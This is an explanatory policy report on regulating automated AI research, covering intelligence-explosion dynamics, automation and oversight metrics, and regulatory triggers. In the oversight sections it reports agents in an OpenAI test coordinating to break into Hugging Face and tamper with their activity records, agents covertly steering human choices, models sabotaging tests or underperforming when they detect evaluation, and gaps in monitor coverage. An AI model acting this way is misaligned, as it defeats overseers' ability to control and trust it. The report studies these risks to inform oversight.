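# Proposals to Restrict or Require Disclosure of Fully Automated AI Research

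## What fully automated AI research is and why governments might regulate it

Fully automated AI research is research on artificial intelligence in which no human directs, executes, reviews or authorizes the work. Public evidence does not show that any company has reached it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, states that people at the leading companies still set the broad direction of research and make the most important decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. AI systems already do much of the other work. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now use their own systems to write most of their code, and some expect to hand over the remaining work in 2027 or 2028.

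Legislators and policy researchers have responded with proposals, most of them from 2026, that would require developers to report such research to a government, get permission for it, limit it or give it up. Whether any of these rules makes sense depends on how automation would affect the pace of AI progress and human control over it. These effects are hard to discuss, partly because writers use the same terms to mean different things.

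### Terms that writers often run together

AI research automation means that AI systems do some or all of the work of building AI that human researchers and engineers used to do. In its mildest form, AI assists an engineer, who asks a model for a piece of code, reads the result and decides what to do with it. In fully automated research, AI systems do all of the work.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Usage of the term varies widely. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it even where humans still do almost all the work and where the gains quickly fizzle out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) notes that others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement.

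*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, use a much stricter definition, under which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

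AI assistance, full automation and recursive self-improvement (RSI) can each occur without an intelligence explosion. Assistance already has. Chan and colleagues describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady, although AI took over most of the coding during that time. Full automation need not cause an explosion because, if each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress can slow even in a laboratory with no human staff. RSI would then continue in ever smaller steps. The mathematician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an explosion in 1965, therefore went too far when he wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines.

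AI research could also speed up substantially before it is fully automated. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, criticised a risk report by Anthropic for missing this possibility.

Forecasts of automation and forecasts of acceleration can differ widely. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a METR pilot study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of prediction) gave 8%. The difference between automation and acceleration explains only part of the gap, because the forecasts were also made nine months apart.

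### The feedback loop

The argument that automation could lead to an explosion depends on a loop in which AI does research that improves AI, and the improved AI then does more research. Chan and colleagues focus on software, meaning the algorithms, data, code and methods that go into AI, because a developer can use an improved system for research almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

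In one half of the loop, better AI systems enlarge the research workforce. Once a company has trained a system that can do a researcher's job, it can run as many copies as its computers allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers frontier companies employ now. The estimate assumes that a system with expert skill would cost about as much to run as today's systems do.

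In the other half, the enlarged workforce builds the next systems. Some improvements reduce the computing power each copy needs, so the same computers can run more copies. Others make each copy more capable. Either way, the effective workforce grows and the loop repeats. Older technologies have had similar loops (better chips run better chip-design software), but people still did much of the work. In automated AI research, people do fewer and fewer of the tasks, so each software advance speeds up a larger share of the work.

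Does each turn of the loop then come faster than the one before? The workforce grows, but good ideas become harder to find, and the balance between the two is what economists call the returns to research effort, or r. Roughly, r is the number of times that software quality doubles when research effort doubles once. Under full automation a doubling of software quality also doubles the workforce, which closes the circle:

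- If r is below 1, the doubled workforce produces less than one further doubling. Progress slows and fades.
- If r is exactly 1, the two forces cancel out and progress continues at the same rate.
- If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, for as long as r stays there. It must eventually fall below 1, since computation has physical limits.

The model behind this comes from the economics of innovation. Let A be software quality and E the effective amount of research labour. Then

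dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how much output extra researchers add when they work at the same time, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With full automation E is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises with A only if λ is larger than β, in other words if r = λ/β is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which happens to have the same threshold.)

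Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r, based on historical data from three subfields of AI research, range from 1.2 to 1.9. The averages across the three subfields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Because the difference is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as recent estimates suggest, all nine take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

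This calculation assumes that r holds and nothing else gets in the way. The estimates of r are shaky. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, one to 0.38. During the years the data cover, developers were also adding computing power very quickly, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from hardware, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, which would make them too low.

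The λ value of 1.40 also looks odd. Ord gives the usual restriction that λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. A value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the staff more than doubles the output. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r the same lengthens the 17 months to about 23. The timing is therefore sensitive to λ, but progress still accelerates unless r is really below 1.

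### What could slow the loop

The value of r already reflects diminishing returns but not the other frictions, any of which could delay the loop even if r is well above 1.

Computing power is probably the most studied bottleneck. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and millions of automated researchers would have to share a roughly fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this in 2025, and Chan and colleagues interpret the limited data as suggesting that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at large scale, but developers already extrapolate from very small ones. Some algorithms also help mainly when used with a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which the available computing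 power caps the gains from better algorithms, so capabilities eventually stagnate if the stock of chips is fixed.

Training data could also run short. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Developers have partly avoided this limit in mathematics and coding, where a model can generate its own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. This method partly suits AI research but is mostly unsuited to biology, where feedback comes from slow and expensive laboratory work.

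Tasks that resist automation also limit how much AI can speed up research. In an online discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, one reader calculated that if half of a team's time goes to work other than coding, and neither kind of work can substitute for the other, even free and instant coding could at most double output. Cunningham and colleagues similarly expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up the parts of model training it is good at until the remaining parts limit progress. Tom Davidson and colleagues have shown that fast enough automation of software and hardware research together could in principle overcome such bottlenecks, but there are no good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

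Finally, training a large model can take three months or more. Ord proves that if every cycle of the loop takes at least some minimum time, capabilities cannot reach infinity in finite time, no matter how large each improvement is. This rules out an explosion in the strict sense that Cunningham and colleagues use, but there could still be one in the looser sense of years of progress compressed into months, because growth with a fixed cycle time can still be faster than any exponential. Developers can also shorten the cycle by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run.

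### Is the loop already strong enough?

Sceptics have long argued that the case for an explosion rests on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists several of these sceptics, including the philosopher David Thorstad. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues took a quantitative approach, looking for a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI speeds up AI progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. An explosion, as Chan and colleagues define it, requires at least this kind of acceleration.

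They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. On their estimates, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. To estimate the actual gain, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. A roughly fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The authors think the engineers' figure is very likely an overestimate, which would make the true gain even lower. METR had similar doubts about an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and objected to its sample size and framing, among other things.

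The margin between 9% and 15% is smaller than it looks, though. The 15% assumes a return to research of exactly 1. With the 1.4 implied by Chan and colleagues' averages, it would drop to about 11%, although the two papers count research inputs somewhat differently. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the return has been increasing. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

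Pistillo and colleagues cite a later figure that points the same way. In November 2026, METR assessed that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that its internal AI systems were a likely contributor. More staff and chips can also raise the rate, so the doubling is not evidence of a loop that runs on its own. One would also expect AI to speed up progress on well-specified tasks first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising an algorithm, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and they think an acceleration limited to narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term.

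### Why governments might intervene

Faster progress would also bring benefits sooner, including medical cures. The case for regulation is based on three concerns that Chan and colleagues describe.

One concern is that AI progress would outrun society's response. Defences could keep up in computer security, where attack and defence are both largely digital and AI can speed up both. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one patient at a time. Ord adds that larger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from harm caused by moderately powerful systems. However, AI might also speed up safety research, and systems might become superhuman in a few fields long before they do so in general, which would leave more time to respond.

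Another concern is the loss of human oversight. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems, and over time they lose the expertise to recognise them. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could then influence the training of its successor or sabotage the tests meant to catch it. Pistillo and colleagues say this risk does not depend on RSI or an intelligence explosion. It can arise whenever a developer hands research to agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) without being able to verify their goals. Keeping a person nominally in charge may not help much. In 86% of cases in a trial they cite, people chose the option that their AI agent had covertly favoured.

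Developers have already lost control of agents on a smaller scale. In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of hacking ability in which some 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation. Many of them coordinated with each other and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained private information and tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. Because the test was not AI research, the incident is evidence about how well a developer can contain its agents, but it provides little evidence about automated research itself.

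The last concern is concentration of power. Checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no actor can vastly outperform the others. An intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and that prospect might tempt a rival state to strike first. Inside a country, a few people with secret access to the best systems could put pressure on institutions, and a government that had automated its key functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or hold power. Rivals tend to catch up as technology spreads, which works against concentration, but during rapid acceleration a lag of a few months would leave them much further behind than it does now.

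These concerns do not all call for the same rule. A government worried about the pace of progress would want to know how fast capabilities are growing, while one worried about oversight would want to know who reviews the work and who can authorize a training run, even if progress had not sped up.

### Research before public release

A developer automates its own research through internal deployment, which is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it. Internal deployment often happens before the public sees the system, and sometimes the system is never released.

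Suppose a law requires a safety report whenever a developer releases a model. If a model finishes training in January, works on its successor through the spring and is released in June, the developer doesn't have to file a report until June, when the research is already done. A developer that keeps the model for its own use never has to file one. If research moved ten times faster than it does today, those five months would produce about four years of progress at the current rate.

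A report at release also lacks the information needed for this purpose. Pistillo and colleagues note that such reports cover individual models and leave out how a company organises its research and how much of it agents do. A developer can make an existing model a better researcher without releasing anything, by training it further or changing the software and tools around it.

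## Measuring how much AI research is automated

A government that wanted information about the research itself, and not only about released models, would have to decide what to measure. There are three kinds of measures available: how much of the research AI does, how fast AI progresses, and how much of the research humans still oversee. A company can score high on one and low on another. For example, AI might write all of a company's code while progress continues at the same pace as before, or people might lose track of the work long before AI does all of it.

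Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) give the broadest list of measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Their 14 metrics range from benchmark scores to counts of attempted sabotage by AI systems, and they recommend combining several because each has known flaws. Since the paper appeared in March, developers have published some of their own figures, and METR has measured the pace of progress inside Anthropic.

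### How much of the work AI does

Code is the easiest part of the work to count. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026 Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase. In January 2025 the share was in the low single digits, according to the September paper on intelligence explosions by Chan and colleagues. The share can now rise by less than ten percentage points, however much more of the research is automated. It also counts code for a routine test the same as code for a new training method. And people produce more code when it takes less effort. The online discussion of Kwa's post gives an example from product development, where a team can now test more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

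OpenAI publishes a ratio of agent effort to human labour, and as of November 2026 its research organisation used 5.7 agent workdays for every human workday. Agents would be doing about 85% of the work if the two kinds of workday were worth the same, but they are not. Ten agents that try ten versions of one fix count as ten agents' worth of effort but may produce only one fix. Pistillo and colleagues give an extreme case, in which OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to produce its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. A few projects like that would dominate any ratio of agents to people. The ratio has no upper limit, unlike the share of code, but it can keep rising as computing gets cheaper even if the staff do the same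 work as before.

A better measure starts from a list of tasks. Researchers think of ideas and choose among them, design experiments, run them and analyse the results, and AI may do nearly all of one step and little of another. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published a taxonomy of these tasks. It includes decisions as well as labour, such as which experiment to run next, whether to commit a large amount of computing power to a project, and which changes to put into the company's main model. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, credit Denain, Kwon and Ho of Epoch AI with the scale that goes with it. The scale rates each task at one of six automation levels, from AL0 to AL5:

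- AL0: AI has no part in the task.
- AL1 and AL2: AI gives lighter forms of help than at AL3.
- AL3, "AI collaborates": AI does large chunks of the task under close human direction, while people make the decisions and put the pieces together.
- AL4, "AI leads": AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.
- AL5: AI does the task with full autonomy.

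Suppose an engineer wants a piece of training code to run faster. At AL3 she chooses the approach, asks an agent for the parts and assembles them. At AL4 she asks for faster code, steps in if the agent goes wrong and approves the finished version. At AL5 the agent decides the code should be faster, changes it and deploys it without her.

Anthropic applied the scale to its own AI research and development and found that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3. None of the categories that Anthropic measured was at AL5. Anthropic likewise writes in *When AI builds itself* that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor autonomously.

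Anthropic's own models made these ratings, as the company acknowledged when it published them in September. The 26% is therefore self-reported, both because the developer issued it and because the systems being assessed helped produce it. A newer model may also apply the scale differently from an older one, so changing the rater could move the index even if the work stayed the same. No outside body has published a check of the ratings.

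The rise in the index's AL4 share to 26% does not show that companies are handing over important decisions, because a person still approves the output at AL4. Pistillo and colleagues present the rise as a sign that companies are handing over such decisions, including safety assessments and decisions to deploy a model, but they also report that senior staff keep the most consequential ones. Extrapolating the AL4 share also cannot show when developers will remove human supervision, because people would still supervise every task even if Claude led them all. One such extrapolation, by Benjamin Todd, is relayed by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In it, Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year.

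Another weakness of the index is that it is an average. A company might have ten lines of research, each made up of ten tasks, with AI leading 26 of the 100 tasks. AI might lead two or three tasks in every line, so that people closely direct most of the work everywhere. Or it might lead every task in two of the lines and six tasks elsewhere. In those two lines, agents would propose the experiments, run them, judge the results and use them in the next round, while people approved what came out. The index would be 26% in both cases, but only the second would include a research loop that runs with little human direction.

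Figures for each type of task might not reveal the loop, because in both companies AI could lead two or three out of ten coding tasks, two or three out of ten data tasks, and so on. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want developers to report the automation level for each type of task and to flag any line of research in which every task is at AL4 or above. A developer could avoid the flag by leaving one trivial task in each line to a person, or by defining the lines very broadly, so someone else would have to define them.

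The March paper by Chan and colleagues also includes indirect signs of automation that companies could take from their ordinary records. As AI does more of the research, a company might use more of its computing power to run models internally and spend a larger share of its research budget on computing. These figures are harder to inflate than a rating, although chip prices and researchers' salaries would also affect them. The number of researchers is less useful than it seems. A company that automated everything would need few of them, but until then each may become more valuable, because the work people still do limits the pace of the rest. Headcount could stay level or even rise until shortly before full automation, so a government that waited for it to fall would have very little warning.

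Records of how researchers spend their time could give an early sign of automation. Software could classify what is on researchers' screens and show whether they are moving from writing code and designing experiments to instructing agents and checking their output. Staff might object to the surveillance. The software would also miss any thinking that people do away from the screen, and a change in company priorities could look like automation in the data.

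Benchmarks measure what AI could do in research, which may be far from what a company lets it do. Most test software engineering, and few test the choice of research ideas. Strong models also soon reach the maximum score. Chan and colleagues also propose controlled experiments that compare AI working alone, people working alone, and the two together. If mixed teams do better than AI alone, people are still contributing. Such experiments are expensive and require skilled participants, and the results depend on which tasks the organisers pick.

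### How fast progress goes

Even a perfect figure for the share of work that AI does would be a poor guide to the pace of research. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows why. Let p be the share of the work that AI speeds up, measured by the time it used to take, and let s be the factor by which AI speeds it up. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the part that AI leaves alone still takes 1 − p and the rest now takes p/s. The job as a whole therefore gets faster by

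speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With s = 10, so that AI does its part ten times as fast as people did, the results are:

| Share of work that AI speeds up (p) | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times |
| 100% | 10 times |

Going from 90% to 99% automation can speed up research more than going from 50% to 90%, although the share rises by only nine points. A measure that looks saturated at 90% can therefore miss much of the acceleration still to come. The speedup also depends on how fast AI does its share of the work. If AI does 90% of the work twice as fast as people did, the whole job goes 1.8 times as fast, rising to ten times as fast if AI takes no time at all.

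Anthropic has found that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without that wait, they would finish about five times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues expect this kind of gain to tempt companies to remove people from the process, and the temptation grows as waiting for people accounts for more of the remaining delay.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks done one after another. Researchers change the list when some tasks become easy, and their experiments also depend on computing power, so finding the pace of progress requires measuring it directly.

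On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They wanted to find out how much progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. According to extracts reproduced by thezvi, they had access to benchmark scores of unreleased models, records of how efficient the company's algorithms had become, data on computing power, headcount and spending on agents, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

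METR compared growth in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the composite benchmark score described earlier, before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement, the rough doubling mentioned earlier, also drew on the other evidence and had a wider range, about 1.3 to 3 times.

Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 times alongside its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these had finished training between July and October. An observer with access only to released models would have seen a smaller acceleration at a later date.

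METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae, it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this number was very uncertain. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, and AI added the other 0.7. Staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting researchers and that its fully autonomous contributions were still minor. The pace had thus roughly doubled while people were still in charge of the research, and a measure of full automation alone would not have shown this speedup.

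METR itself gave two reasons to think that 1.9 is too high. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, where AI tends to improve fastest, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. METR also noted that the figure would be too low as a guide to the future if automating more tasks sped up progress further. It saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work and it had little confidence in this finding.

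Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its general conclusions and state whether they depended on the missing material, but it conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason carries some weight for anyone worried about the pace of AI progress, but it also supports giving the evidence to a government in confidence, since that would not reveal it to competitors.

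The assessment also narrowed in scope. METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, this check was dropped midway. The assessment therefore provides an outside estimate of how fast capabilities are growing, but not of the resources devoted to keeping them safe. A voluntary arrangement allows this because the company can decide what outsiders may inspect.

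Staff surveys suggest a much larger effect than the index does. In informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model in October reported being around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR had also objected that the questions were too coarse, and said its own previous research showed how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers of this kind.

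Nobody has a reliable way to convert the productivity of individuals into the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated earlier in 2026 that doubling overall progress would take about 40 times normal productivity, roughly ten times the gain it was then seeing. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, disputes this in its blog post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that staff working about five times as fast would be enough. If Redwood is right, a true twelvefold gain would imply more than the doubling METR found, so the employees would have to be overestimating, whereas under Anthropic's estimate a twelvefold gain would be too small to double progress. Because the two estimates differ by a factor of eight, a regulator could learn little about the pace of progress from a survey. Employees would also have a reason to report smaller gains if they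 knew that their answers would trigger a legal duty.

Outsiders can track progress from public data, although later and less precisely than insiders can. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of capability clearly accelerated around the release of reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) in 2024. It warned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose results are harder to verify. The most recent acceleration at Anthropic started at least a year later and partly involves models that nobody outside the company can test.

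Another measure of pace is the amount of computing power a developer needs to reach a fixed score. If a model needs half as much this year as last year, efficiency has doubled. Chan and colleagues include this among their March metrics but warn that it does not show what caused the gain. In one comparison they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A company could therefore record a large gain in efficiency just by buying more chips. The measure also does not track the best possible score, which might stay the same even as efficiency improves.

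### How much humans still oversee

An increase in automation does not by itself reveal what happens to oversight. In the March paper, Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, and they are mainly interested in the gap between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. Automation can widen the gap by producing more code and more experiments than people can check. It can also narrow it, because agents leave detailed logs, tolerate constant monitoring and can help to review each other's work. Six of the 14 metrics bear directly on this gap. Chan and colleagues judge how feasible each would be and how reluctant companies would be to share it:

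| Metric | What the company would record | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight red-teaming | How often the company's systems catch an AI that testers have instructed to sabotage research | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Misalignment evaluations | How readily a model deceives, cheats or sabotages work in a test | High | Low to moderate |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | What AI contributed to decisions such as starting a large training run, according to staff | Low to moderate | High |
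| Researcher time allocation | How much time staff spend checking AI output | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI-generated work, who had reviewed it and when the defects came to light | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to undermine real research, and how serious they were | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |

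Misalignment evaluations are the easiest metric to collect, but they are becoming less useful because models increasingly recognise tests and behave better during them. Records of real incidents avoid this problem, but a company that monitors its agents poorly will find fewer incidents, so a low count can mean good behaviour or poor monitoring.

Developers already publish a little about how they review their agents. Pistillo and colleagues used Anthropic's figures to estimate what share of transcripts, the records of what agents do, a person sees. AI monitors on the company's most-used internal platform flag about 100,000 transcripts a week that look harmful, or roughly one or two in every thousand. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People review about 50 of them, or one in every one to two million.

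The calculation combines figures from two Anthropic publications and is valid only if both describe the same monitors at about the same time. It covers one platform and counts only the dedicated safety reviews that follow a flag, not engineers reading output they requested from an agent. The true share of agent activity that any person looks at is therefore certainly higher. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its agents' coding sessions were escalated for review. That is 10 to 200 times Anthropic's share, but the companies may define sessions and reviews differently, so the comparison is weak evidence of which company is more careful.

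Oversight can be good even when people read only a tiny share of the transcripts. A person could learn a lot from reading 50 if the monitors and the filters behind them always picked the worst ones, but reading 5,000 might not help much if they missed those. The important measure is how often a serious problem gets past every check, which can't be determined from the share of transcripts reviewed.

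Pistillo and colleagues suggest hiding known flaws in agents' work, such as a code change that gives an attacker secret access, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport authorities similarly project images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays and record how many the screeners spot. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, has run tests of this kind on the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but no company has published such a test of its human reviewers. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively test its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

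The result would depend on how the rule defined a miss. Under Pistillo and colleagues' proposed wording, a flaw counts as found once a monitor has flagged it. But only about one in 2,000 of Anthropic's flags reaches a person, so the company could get credit for catching a flaw even if a filter discarded the flag before anyone saw it. A stricter version would count a flaw as found only when someone had dealt with it. A developer would also score well if it planted obvious flaws, and reviewers who suspected a test would pay more attention than usual, so an outsider should choose the flaws and the timing.

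Speed also matters, because agents keep working while people decide what to do. Pistillo and colleagues propose adding up three delays: from an agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the start of human review, and from the review to a remedy. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI then took two and a half hours to stop the run. A company that reported only the time from flag to review would have made its response seem almost immediate.

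A government could also take a sudden rise in this total as a warning that reviewers cannot keep up. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags and calculate that people reviewing 50 a week would need about two years. Their example is not realistic for Anthropic, where 5,000 flags would add only 5% to the weekly total and people never see most flags. The time to a remedy would be more informative if it covered only serious flags. Even then, a developer could improve its figures by making its monitors less sensitive, so the measure should be used alongside the planted flaws.

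Other indicators cover what agents are allowed to do. The March paper by Chan and colleagues suggests listing the actions that AI systems can take with and without human approval. Pistillo and colleagues would add how much computing power agents can use for experiments they choose themselves, and what access they have to training runs and to the tests that companies use to evaluate models. An agent with a large computing budget could try out new designs for the next model and affect how the company trains it, while an agent at the same automation level that can only make existing code run faster has little influence over that model. A limit on computing power would have to apply to groups of agents that can coordinate as well as to each agent, because a thousand agents with small budgets could otherwise pool them.

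Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the decisions they reserve for humans, such as whether to start a large training run, deploy a model internally or shut an agent down. It is not yet clear what companies would list. Anthropic is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but has not named them. The research decisions in Epoch AI's taxonomy do not include safety decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents, so a developer could report the automation level of every task in the taxonomy and still leave out the decisions that matter most for control.

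A company that lists decisions reserved for humans also needs evidence that it follows the list. Pistillo and colleagues would have companies describe every case in which an agent made a reserved decision. They also suggest planting flawed proposals among those that agents submit for approval and measuring how many the human decision-makers reject. This test would show whether managers defer to agents as readily as the people in the trial described earlier did.

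Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of the figures Anthropic and OpenAI have published shows whether staff understand the work they approve. The closest is how often people intervene in an agent's task, but someone can intervene just because the result looks wrong, without having read the code. Bodkin and colleagues propose measuring understanding directly, with something like an oral examination. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research, and the people responsible would explain, without help from AI, its design, how it works and what they found. They would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably.

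Bodkin and colleagues also looked at leading open-source AI projects, whose records are public. The amount of code had increased, but people wrote fewer review comments per line, and automated accounts received far fewer comments than others. This fits their view that reviewers are falling behind, but fewer comments can also mean that the code has improved or that reviewers have moved their checks elsewhere. Frontier developers could determine which explanation is right for their own code from records they already keep.

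## Definitions and thresholds a rule could use

Companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named a value at which it would limit that research. A law would need such a value, or another condition that an official can check, as its trigger, the condition that brings a legal duty into force. A trigger can depend on what a model can do, how autonomously a company uses it, how fast research progresses, how much computing power goes into training, or how much human oversight has declined.

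A trigger can cover ordinary engineering, so that developers file reports about work that is no riskier than it was five years ago. It can also miss a closed loop, in which AI systems propose experiments, run them, judge the results and use those results to train the next model with little or no human involvement. If the trigger gives a warning only after research has sped up, there is less time to respond.

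### Five kinds of trigger

Under a capability trigger, a duty would start once a model passed certain tests, for example by improving a training method without help. The regulator would get the results from the developer or from its own testers. Chan and colleagues class such tests as leading indicators, since a developer can run them before it gives the model any real research to do. But a test result doesn't show how a company uses the model. A company that used a strong model only to answer customers' emails would have the same duty as one that let a thousand copies of it run experiments. The duty can also start too late, because a model may detect the test and underperform, or the developer may give it better tools afterward.

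An autonomy trigger depends on how agents are used. The regulator would need records of who started each agent, what the agent could do without asking and who approved the result, and could sort these records using the AL scale. The trigger fires when working practices change, usually after a capable model exists but possibly well before progress speeds up.

If a rule covered only research without any human involvement, a developer could escape it by having one manager, nominally in charge, approve each training run. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between AI scientists, issued a statement that no AI system should be able to improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". Bodkin and colleagues reply that approval is meaningless if the person giving it does not understand the work.

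They also cite a description of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Cherny puts Anthropic on step 3 and "pushing toward 4". On step 4, Claude starts most of the agents, hundreds or thousands run at once, and a person sets the aim and looks only at exceptions. Cherny calls the loop at that step "fully closed", but a company's lawyer could still argue that a human directs it. A lower threshold would avoid that argument. Pistillo and colleagues' flag, for example, applies to any line of research in which every task is at AL4 or above, even while a person still supervises and approves the work. It would also flag more work that people supervise well.

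A pace trigger depends on how much AI has sped up progress, regardless of who does the work. The regulator would compare recent growth in capability with an earlier baseline and estimate how much of the difference AI had caused. Of the five, this trigger most closely matches the worry about an intelligence explosion, and it can detect acceleration in a company where people still make all the decisions.

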